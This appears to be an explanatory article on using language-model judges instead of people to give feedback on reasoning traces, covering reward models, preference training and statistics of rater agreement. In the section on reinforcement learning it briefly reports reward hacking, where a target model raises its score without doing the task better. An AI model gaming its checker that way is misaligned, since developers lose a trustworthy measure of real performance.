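# Can language models stand in for people when giving feedback on reasoning?

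## Reasoning traces and the feedback given on them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) count every written step as part of the trace, including the last one, which states the answer.

Developers improve these models with feedback on their traces. A rater reads a trace and records what is right or wrong with it, and the model either learns from this feedback or uses it immediately. The rater can be a person, but is often a judge, a language model that scores, compares or labels another model's output. A proxy is a judge that gives feedback a person would otherwise have given. The target model is the one that learns from the feedback or is guided by it.

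A grade-school problem is enough to show what the feedback looks like. A bakery bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 18 rolls in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, then packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does it fill? Suppose the target model writes:

1. 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls.
2. The bakery sells 18 + 20 = 38 rolls.
3. That leaves 60 − 38 = 32 rolls.
4. 32 rolls in bags of 2 make 16 bags.

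Step 3 is wrong, since 60 − 38 is 22, and the bakery actually fills 11 bags. Step 4 is harder to judge because it divides correctly but uses the wrong number.

### Forms of feedback

The easiest feedback to give is a verdict on the final answer. If the correct answer is 11, a trace that ends in 16 fails. A few lines of code can check this when the answer is a plain number, but a judge helps when a correct answer can be written in many ways. *VerifyBench* (2025) instructs its judge to compare the final result with a reference answer and disregard any errors in the earlier steps.

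That last instruction can let faulty traces pass. If step 4 had read "32 rolls in bags of 2 make 11 bags", two mistakes would have cancelled out and the trace would have passed. Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set.

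Step labels catch such cases because the rater judges each step. Everyone would pass the bakery's first two steps and fail the third, but the verdict on the fourth depends on the labeling convention. Under the prompt printed in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paragraph that relies on an earlier mistake also gets a 0, so the judge should return 1, 1, 0, 0, plus a separate label for the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral (neutral covers steps that are valid but misleading or unhelpful), and used labels only up to the first error. In ProcessBench, the judge gives only the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if there is none, so the correct answer for the bakery is 2. Its makers chose this format because it is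 debatable whether anything after the first error is correct. Two careful raters can therefore disagree about step 4 without either having misread it, and any figure for agreement between judges and people partly reflects the convention they used.

Prompts for step labels also differ in whether they include worked examples and in how much they require besides the label. The prompt in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) shows the judge a solution that adds 32 and 42 chocolates to get 84, with the faulty step marked. The prompt in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) requires a label and a comment on every sentence, then an overall verdict.

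To give a preference, the rater compares two traces and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. If the bakery trace is paired with one that gets 22 rolls and 11 bags, the rater should pick the second. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge gets a question and two answers, then names a winner or declares a tie. Because judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, they ran the prompt twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. A preference label doesn't show where the error is or establish that the winner is right, since the better of two traces can still be wrong.

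A score is a number given to a single trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which instructs the model to write a step-by-step analysis and then rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Such a prompt doesn't specify how much one subtraction error should lower the score, so the bakery trace could get a 3 or a 7.

The details of the prompt matter whatever form the feedback takes. In the 2023 judging study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. That fell to 6 when the judge reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it had a reference solution to grade against. GPT-4 is an old model now and 20 trials are few, but a judge's performance clearly depends on its instructions and the other information it is given, as well as on the model.

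All of these judgements can wait until the trace is finished, but a written comment can arrive while the model is still reasoning. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Think-with-Me that works this way. The system pauses the target model when it produces a word such as "wait", which in these traces tends to introduce a check or a new approach. A person or a proxy then reads the problem and the trace so far, and chooses one of four verdicts based on whether the reasoning is sound and whether it already contains a final answer. The system inserts the resulting feedback into the trace between special markers, and the target model continues from there.

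If the bakery trace is paused after step 3, the proxy should judge it "irrational and incomplete" and suggest redoing the subtraction. If the trace were sound and finished, the feedback would be to stop. The proxy gets no reference answer, so it has to detect without one that 60 − 38 is not 32.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

A prompted judge is a general language model given instructions in plain words. Its user can change the standard by editing the prompt, and the judge can explain its verdict. By contrast, developers train a reward model on labelled examples to give a trace a numerical score, and its weights encode the standard.

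An outcome reward model gives one score for the whole trace, while a process reward model scores every step. Given a problem *x* and steps *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the process reward model estimates the probability that step *y*ₜ is correct. Lightman's team multiplied the step probabilities to get a score for the full trace. If the four bakery steps got 0.99, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.04, the product would be about 0.002, while a corrected trace with every step near 0.98 would score about 0.92.

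*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the term "process reward model" has a second meaning. Some of these models estimate the chance that the trace will still reach the right answer. Suppose step 3 contains a mistake, but the target model corrects it and reaches the right answer in three out of ten continuations. Step 3 should then score near 0 for correctness, but 0.3 for the chance of reaching the right answer.

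The two meanings correspond to different ways of getting labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, automated judging, and sampled continuations, where the developer lets a model finish the trace many times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. A proxy can therefore replace people either by giving feedback to the target model directly or by labeling data for a reward model that gives the feedback later. After training a large process reward model on human labels, Lightman and colleagues used it to label data for small ones in their smaller experiments.

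Training can make a model much better at finding errors without changing its size. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter maths model prompted as a judge averaged 19.9 out of 100 at finding the first error. After fine-tuning on the human step labels that Lightman's team had released, the same model reached 56.5. But o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 with only a prompt, and most of the other process reward models in the test did worse than the stronger prompted judges. A prompted judge can work through a solution before giving a verdict, whereas a conventional reward model scores it in a single pass.

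### How the feedback reaches the target model

The claim that feedback improved accuracy is common in this literature, and it can mean several things depending on how the feedback was used.

The developer may have used it to train a reward model. Accuracy may then refer to how often the reward model detects the bakery's bad subtraction. At that stage the target model hasn't changed.

Reinforcement learning changes the target model. The model writes traces, and a checker, judge or reward model assigns each one a reward. Training then makes traces like the high-reward ones more likely. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the target model writes several traces for one problem, and each trace's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four bakery traces earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about +1.73 for that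 trace and −0.58 for each of the others, so training makes that trace more likely and the others less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes. This makes possible reward hacking, in which the target model raises its score without doing the task better.

Better accuracy after reinforcement learning ought to mean that the target model now solves more problems by itself. Even then it matters which errors the experimenters counted. Uesato and colleagues compared a model that had learned only from whether its final answers were right with one that had imitated human-written solutions. They got 23.5% and 22.3% of final answers wrong, nearly a tie. Among solutions with the right answer, though, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. (Raters disagreed enough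 to leave wide margins around both of those last figures.)

*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that uses preference labels without a reward model. It trains the target model directly on the pairs, so that the preferred trace becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here "accuracy" sometimes means the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks the same way the rater did. A model can improve on that measure without solving more problems.

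In best-of-N, the target model writes N traces for a problem, a reward model or judge scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems this way. They presented the result as a test of the reward model, since the model writing the solutions stayed the same. Because best-of-N doesn't change the target model, the user has to generate and score N traces for every question to get the gain. The method also fails when all N traces are wrong.

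It can be hard to tell from a single error rate how much of an improvement came from selecting better samples and how much from training a better model. With 96 samples per problem, Uesato's team cut final-answer errors from 22.3% to 14.1% when they used a process reward model to select answers instead of a majority vote. Adding reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model, while still selecting among 96 samples, lowered the error rate to 12.9%. Most of the improvement came from better selection, and only a little from a better target model.

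Think-with-Me gives the model feedback while it is in use, which makes it even harder to separate the model's own ability from the proxy's help. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter target model scored 40% alone and 73.85% with comments from its proxy. But Wang and colleagues had also used GRPO to train it to act on comments. Without that training, the same model with the same proxy scored 33.75%, lower than it did alone. The 73.85% therefore measures the trained model and the proxy together, and is little evidence of how well the target model would do without the proxy.

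### Why replace people at all

Checking a trace properly is slow and labour-intensive. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of recent olympiad problems, that 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps took over 500 hours of human labour, or roughly 16 minutes a step, including reviews. Lightman's team needed about 800,000 step labels, on easier problems, to train one reward model.

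Annotators may also lack the expertise they need. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over competition problems until the organisers gave them reference solutions. The organisers discarded about 30% of the solutions being annotated, mainly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on where the first error was.

Reasoning traces can also be very long. The bakery trace has four lines, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, one 32-billion-parameter model averaged more than 21,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a set of programming problems. Few people would closely read even one trace of that length, let alone read them all day.

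The volume of feedback is a stronger reason than speed to use a proxy instead of people. In the same study, people and the proxy both needed just under three seconds of feedback time per grade-school problem, but on the 2025 contest problems people took 60 seconds and the proxy 22. Wang and colleagues sampled eight traces per training problem and allowed up to ten comments on each, so a person in the proxy's place might have to write 80 comments for a single problem. They cut each large benchmark to 90 samples for their tests with human feedback, citing the workload.

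Few researchers dispute that model judges are cheaper than people, but researchers disagree about what is lost by using them. Some argue that model feedback can replace human feedback wherever judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Researchers often measure this agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Others argue that human labels are still needed because judges make errors that only people can find and correct. A third group argues that feedback should be evaluated by whether it is correct rather than by its agreement with people.

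## How agreement between judges and people is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If a person and a judge label the same 100 reasoning traces "sound" or "flawed" and agree on 80, they have 80% agreement. With three or more raters, researchers usually average this figure over all pairs of raters.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two raters who flip a coin for every trace will match on about half of them. If each instead calls a random 90% of traces sound, they will match on about 82%, because both will say "sound" on 81% and "flawed" on 1%. Chance matters less when there are more labels to choose from. ProcessBench's judges name the position of the first wrong step, and two raters guessing among ten equally likely positions would match only 10% of the time. An 80% match on error positions is therefore much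 stronger evidence of real agreement than an 80% match on overall verdicts.

### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for two raters in 1960:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

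Cohen estimated chance from each rater's own habits:

*p*ₑ = Σₖ *p*₁ₖ *p*₂ₖ

where *p*₁ₖ is the share of items to which the first rater gives label *k*, and *p*₂ₖ is the same share for the second rater. Suppose a person calls 50 of 100 traces sound. The judge passes all of those and 30 more, so it calls 80 sound and agrees with the person on 70. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "sound" on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of traces and "flawed" on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

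In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a kappa for any fixed number of raters. Let *N* be the number of items, *n* the number of ratings per item, and *n*ᵢⱼ the number of raters who gave item *i* the label *j*. The agreement on one item is the share of rater pairs that match:

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The observed agreement *P̄* is the average of *P*ᵢ over all items. To estimate chance, Fleiss pooled the labels of all the raters. The share of all labels that are *j* is *p*ⱼ, and two labels drawn at random from the pool match with probability *P̄*ₑ:

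*p*ⱼ = Σᵢ *n*ᵢⱼ / (*Nn*)

*P̄*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ²

κ = (*P̄* − *P̄*ₑ) / (1 − *P̄*ₑ)

With two raters this reduces to Scott's pi, a measure from 1955. In the example of the lenient judge, 65% of the pooled labels are "sound", so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 and Scott's pi is 0.34, against 0.40 for Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, which gives a lower figure when one rater is more lenient. Scott's pi is never higher than Cohen's kappa on the same labels, and the gap grows as the two raters' label rates diverge. Since passing bad work is a serious fault in a proxy, it is worth checking which measure a study used.

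Pooling has a practical advantage too. Different people can label different traces, as long as every trace gets the same number of labels.

Correcting for chance agreement can change a comparison considerably. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports both percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa for the people who labelled several datasets. Trained annotators who answered questions about how news articles framed climate change agreed 79% of the time. Experts who assessed the emotional support that language models offered queer teenagers agreed only 69% of the time, but they had more labels to choose from. The kappas were closer, at 0.57 and 0.53. They imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement on the first task and 34% on the second, which accounts for most of the ten-point gap in percent agreement.

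### The same kappa for a good judge and a bad one

In this example, two people (A and B) and a judge each label the same ten traces "sound" or "flawed".

| Number of traces | Votes for "sound" | Votes for "flawed" | Share of pairs that agree, *P*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A unanimous trace scores 1, and a split trace scores 1/3 because only one of the three pairs of ratings agrees. With seven unanimous traces and three split ones, the observed agreement is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80.

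Chance agreement depends on each label's share of the votes. "Sound" received 15 + 4 + 1 = 20 votes and "flawed" received 10, so chance agreement is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.556. Observed agreement is 0.80, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.80 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.55.

Fleiss' kappa does not depend on who cast which vote. If the judge was the lone dissenter on all three split traces, the two people agreed perfectly and the judge was the only source of disagreement. If A was the lone dissenter each time, the judge matched B on every trace and agreed with A as often as B did. Fleiss' kappa is 0.55 in both cases, even though most people would accept the second judge as a stand-in and reject the first.

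| Lone dissenter | A and B | Judge and A | Judge and B | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 100% (κ = 1.00) | 70% (κ = 0.35) | 70% (κ = 0.35) | 0.55 |
| Person A | 70% (κ = 0.35) | 70% (κ = 0.35) | 100% (κ = 1.00) | 0.55 |

The kappas in brackets are Cohen's. Fleiss' kappa measures the consistency of a whole panel and suits panels whose members are interchangeable. A study of proxies is meant to test whether a judge is interchangeable with people, which a single kappa for a mixed panel can't show. Researchers who report Fleiss' kappa for a mixed panel should also report the figure for each pair, or at least the agreement among the people and the agreement between the judge and the people.

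### How high is high enough?

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. On this scale, agreement on the ten traces would be moderate.

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these cut-offs, and others use different ones. Fleiss called anything from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good. Social scientists who use Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, commonly discard data below 0.667 and draw only tentative conclusions below 0.80. A value of 0.62 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but low enough to discard the labels under the convention for alpha.

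Equally accurate raters can also fall into different bands depending on the number of labels. If two raters each pick the correct label 85% of the time, all labels are equally common and their errors are random, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. Their agreement goes from moderate to substantial with no change in accuracy. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. For a proxy, the kappa that people reach with each other on the same items is a much better benchmark than a band such as "substantial".

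Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 traces and the same mix of votes as in the ten-trace example, a 95% confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa would run from about 0.41 to 0.69, which covers all of the "moderate" band and part of the next. With only the original ten, it would run from roughly 0.1 to nearly 1, and even that is optimistic because the approximation behind it is poor for so few traces. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many traces. A study with 100 traces therefore gives little evidence about whether a judge with a kappa of 0.60 is better than one with 0.52, although it can give somewhat more if both judges label the same traces and the researchers analyse the difference directly.

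Step labels can make a sample look larger than it is. Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps come from only 200 solutions, and the labels within a solution are related because a rater who misses an early mistake may also mark the steps that build on it as correct. Researchers commonly calculate a confidence interval for kappa with the bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating kappa each time. For step labels, they should resample whole solutions so that related labels stay together.

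### Scores, rankings and missing labels

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. That's reasonable for "sound" and "flawed", but much less so for scores from 1 to 10, where 6 against 7 is a near miss and 3 against 7 isn't. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ)

where *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater scored *i* and the second scored *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that combination. The penalty is often the squared difference, which makes a miss by four points count sixteen times as much as a miss by one.

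Weighted kappa works only if the labels lie on a meaningful scale. On ProcessBench, it would treat −1 (no error) and 0 (an error in the first step) as close together, although they are opposite verdicts.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares disagreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from all items. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. Alpha also works when some raters skip some traces, as long as each trace it uses has at least two labels. On the ten traces, alpha is 0.565, slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa, because alpha's estimate of chance disagreement never pairs a label with itself. This difference disappears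 in large samples.

Sometimes only the order of the scores matters. In best-of-N, a judge that scores every trace two points too low does no harm because the ranking stays the same. Rank correlation fits this case because it measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, on a scale from −1 to 1. For best-of-N, it should compare traces written for the same problem. Otherwise, a judge could get a high rank correlation across a whole dataset just by giving low scores to traces for hard problems, and still be unable to pick the best of eight attempts at one of them.

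Correlation is a poor guide when a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether to include a trace in a training set. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge whose scores follow human scores closely but are 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.45.

### Comparing the judge with individual people

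Many studies reduce the human labels to a majority vote and report how often the judge matches it. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would match the majority. Counting how often each annotator agrees with the majority gives people an unfair advantage over the judge, because each annotator's own vote helped form that majority. If three people flip coins, any two agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority 75% of the time.

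The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues avoids this by leaving one person out at a time. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and so does the judge. The recommended sample is 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
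3. The judge gets a point for the item if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person gets a point under the same rule, so a tie gives a point to both. Averaging over the items gives two rates, one for the judge and one for the person.
4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the judge. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
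5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the first and second person call a trace sound, the third calls it flawed, and the judge calls it sound. Setting aside the third person leaves two "sound" labels. The judge matches both and the third person matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. Setting aside the first person leaves one "sound" label and one "flawed" label. The judge and the first person each match one of them, so both get a point.

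To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's rates over all the human annotators. This average is the estimated probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator, and it is easier to explain than a kappa.

This definition of "beats" is generous. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, a judge with a rate of 0.75 can beat an expert with a rate of 0.90, given enough items. The allowance is largest for experts, on the grounds that they cost the most to replace. A report that a judge passed means little without the value of ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

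Careless annotators make the test easier to pass, so reports should also include how much the annotators agree with each other. Ties can also allow a useless judge to pass. On one set of summary ratings, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. A small Mistral model with similarly lopsided ratings did pass, while models with more varied ratings did much worse. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels. Tests of judges on mostly sound traces should use this weighting.

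The test needs each person to label many items, but large annotation projects often give each person fewer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the designers of the original test, reports that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. The new version draws three human labels for each item, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the dataset. The judge passes if alpha reliably falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement. If people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so replacing one label must lower alpha by less than 0.04.

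In simulations with known correct labels, a judge more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. Tests on real data covered 18 models and 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With each judge's best prompt, 95 of the combinations passed. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. On an image dataset that also had reference labels, nine setups were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups did. These results are encouraging for the test, but none of the datasets asked for labels on the steps of a reasoning trace.

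Passing this test also means less when people agree little with each other. When alpha among the people was below 0.1, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed, because there was almost no agreement for it to lower. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Han and colleagues compare judges with individuals in a different way. Their 54 judges graded 1,994 answers from question-answering systems against reference answers, and three experts scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first stage, a judge's scores had to correlate with the average of the experts' scores at 0.80 or higher, and 36 judges met this threshold.

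The second stage puts the judge in a group with the three experts and calculates Cohen's kappa for every pair. The judge's kappa is its average over the three experts, and a z-score expresses how far that is from the human level:

*z* = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. The mean was about 0.80 in this study. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if *z* is above 1, meaning that the judge agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 reached the top tier.

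The number of judges in the top tier depends on the cut-off. It is 18 with a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, and 33 with a limit of 1.96. The z-score is also unreliable because σ_human is the spread of only three numbers, one for each pair of the three experts. Han and colleagues recalculate the human figures for each judge's group, so judges with similar kappas can get different z-scores and tiers. GPT-4o and a small Llama model had kappas of 0.728 and 0.730, but z-scores of −1.55 and −2.73. GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a model with 0.804 counted as super-consistent. Comparing the kappas with the human 0.80 is more informative than comparing tiers. However, the kappas measure agreement on grading with a reference answer, which is easier than finding a wrong step without one.

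### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote would record seven of the ten traces as sound and three as flawed. It would not show that the raters had split on three of the ten.

People can have good reasons to disagree, as on step 4 of the bakery trace. If two raters fail every step that depends on an earlier mistake, and a third assesses each step by itself, the majority label for step 4 is "wrong". A judge that passes the step then counts as mistaken, even though it used the same reasonable rule as the third rater. Fixing this takes a clearer instruction rather than more annotators.

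A dissenter may also have noticed something the others missed, especially when the error is subtle and the proof is long. If three people label 100 traces, they might all give the same correct label on 70 and split two to one on the other 30, with each person dissenting ten times. Any two of them would then agree on 80 traces. A judge that always sides with the majority would agree with each person on 90, so it would look more consistent than the people do.

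This judge's accuracy depends on who was right about the 30 split traces. If the majority was right, the judge is right on all 100 traces and each person is right on 90. If the dissenters were right, the judge is right on 70 and each person on 80. The agreement figures are the same in both cases. Han and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their four super-consistent judges, which might be more reliable than any one expert or might be missing real subtleties.

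Comparing the judge with individuals doesn't fully solve this problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Where minority views matter, they suggest changing the scoring, such as by giving more weight to annotators who are more sensitive to the issue being judged or who belong to minority groups. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of people who held different views. When the larger group dominated, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer random errors than the people did.

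One remedy is to test the judge within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with ratings of how safe a chatbot's conversations were. Four models passed when all 123 raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The others failed narrowly, so this is weak evidence against those models. For reasoning traces, the natural groups would be raters who follow different conventions, or specialists and non-specialists.

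It also helps to keep every vote and report the judge's agreement separately for unanimous and split traces, because disagreeing with a unanimous panel is a much worse sign than disagreeing with a two-to-one majority. Published benchmarks often make this impossible because they drop contested items, as ProcessBench did. We can therefore learn little from a judge's ProcessBench score about how it handles solutions that divided the annotators.

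## The case that model feedback can replace human feedback

The argument for replacing people with a model starts from how often people disagree with each other. If two raters choose the same answer 80% of the time, swapping one for the other changes a fifth of the labels. Developers accept that as normal. A model that agrees with people 80% of the time changes no more labels than a new person would, so a developer should lose little by using it. The model is also far cheaper, and the savings can pay for more labels.

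Agreement rates alone can't show whether a model judge can replace people, because the judge's errors might do more harm in training than a person's. Testing this requires training one model on human labels and another on the judge's labels, then comparing the two models.

### Origins in 2023

The best-known agreement figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who built the MT-Bench benchmark to test judges on conversation. It has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. When both raters named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time.

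Those figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. With ties counted, agreement dropped to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement also depends on which answers are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the answers came from closely matched models, and nearly 100% when one model was much better. The pairs of answers used for training often come from a single model, so agreement on them is likely to be at the low end of that range.

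Zheng's team showed people GPT-4's judgements in cases where they had disagreed with it. The participants called the judgements reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Supporters of model feedback can take this as a sign that some of the disagreement is human error, although a fluent explanation can also talk someone out of a correct choice.

In the same paper, GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers when grading mathematics, even though it could solve the problems when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Having GPT-4 write its own solution before it saw the answers, and then use that solution as a reference, prevented most of these failures. Zheng and colleagues therefore treated the failures as something a better procedure could reduce.

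A month earlier, in *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had trained models on the preferences of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving various prompts to several OpenAI models. They wanted to let researchers compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a person whose vote wasn't counted in that majority. Simulated labels cost $12 per thousand comparisons, while human labels cost $300.

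Training methods ranked in almost the same order with simulated feedback as with human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems compared and 0.94 across those the team had trained itself.

But training on the proxy's labels didn't produce equally good models. People compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the starting model for both won 44%. Training on GPT-4's labels gave only about half of the improvement, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With 805 test prompts, the five-point gap between the two trained models is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

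Dubois and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was too consistent to be a realistic stand-in for people. With human labels, responses improved for a while and then got worse as training pushed the reward model's score too high. With GPT-4's labels that decline never appeared, so a researcher who relied on them would have trained for too long. The team reproduced the decline by using the varied panel and flipping a quarter of its labels at random. These noisier labels behaved more like human ones but were worse for training than GPT-4's, and the model trained on them won only 43% of its comparisons.

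Lightman and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning traces in the same month. They wanted to compare ways of training reward models, but this required more step labels than they could afford. They instead used their large process reward model to label solutions for small ones, which were pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. The large model marked a step wrong if it assigned more than a 20% chance of an error, and stopped at the first wrong step, as the human labellers had.

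The small reward models trained on these step labels were better at picking correct solutions than those trained on a single verdict per solution. Even for single verdicts, the large model's labels worked better than labels based on the final answer, because the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman's team concluded that a large reward model can "reliably approximate human supervision" for smaller ones.

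This is the strongest early evidence about reasoning, but it has two gaps. The large model had learned from PRM800K, the team's dataset of human step labels. The team also didn't train any small reward models directly on human labels, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy was lost by using the large model's labels instead. The large model did make labelling mistakes, and in one published example it accepted a probability solution that had counted only half of the favourable outcomes.

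### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the most direct comparison. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF uses a model's feedback instead. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The proxy, Google's PaLM 2 Large, reads a post or conversation and two candidate responses. For summaries, it writes an explanation of which is better before choosing.
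2. It gives a probability that each response is the better one. The researchers repeat this with the order swapped and average the results.
3. They train one reward model on the proxy's labels and another on the original human labels.
4. They use each reward model to train a separate copy of the target model, the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.
5. People rank responses from both trained copies and from a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

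| How often people preferred | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over the baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback over the baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The figures in brackets adjust for length. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer ones, so the adjusted improvement over the baseline is smaller. The two kinds of feedback perform about equally with or without the adjustment. For harmlessness, people judged each response separately and rated 88% harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

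Lee's team also measured how often proxies of different sizes agreed with people about summaries. PaLM 2 Large agreed 78.0% of the time, the Small version 73.8% and the Extra-Small version 62.7%. In earlier research on the same dataset, people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The comparison favors the proxies, because Lee's team tested them only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. The smallest model also had a severe position bias, choosing the same position in 56% of pairs after the researchers swapped the two summaries.

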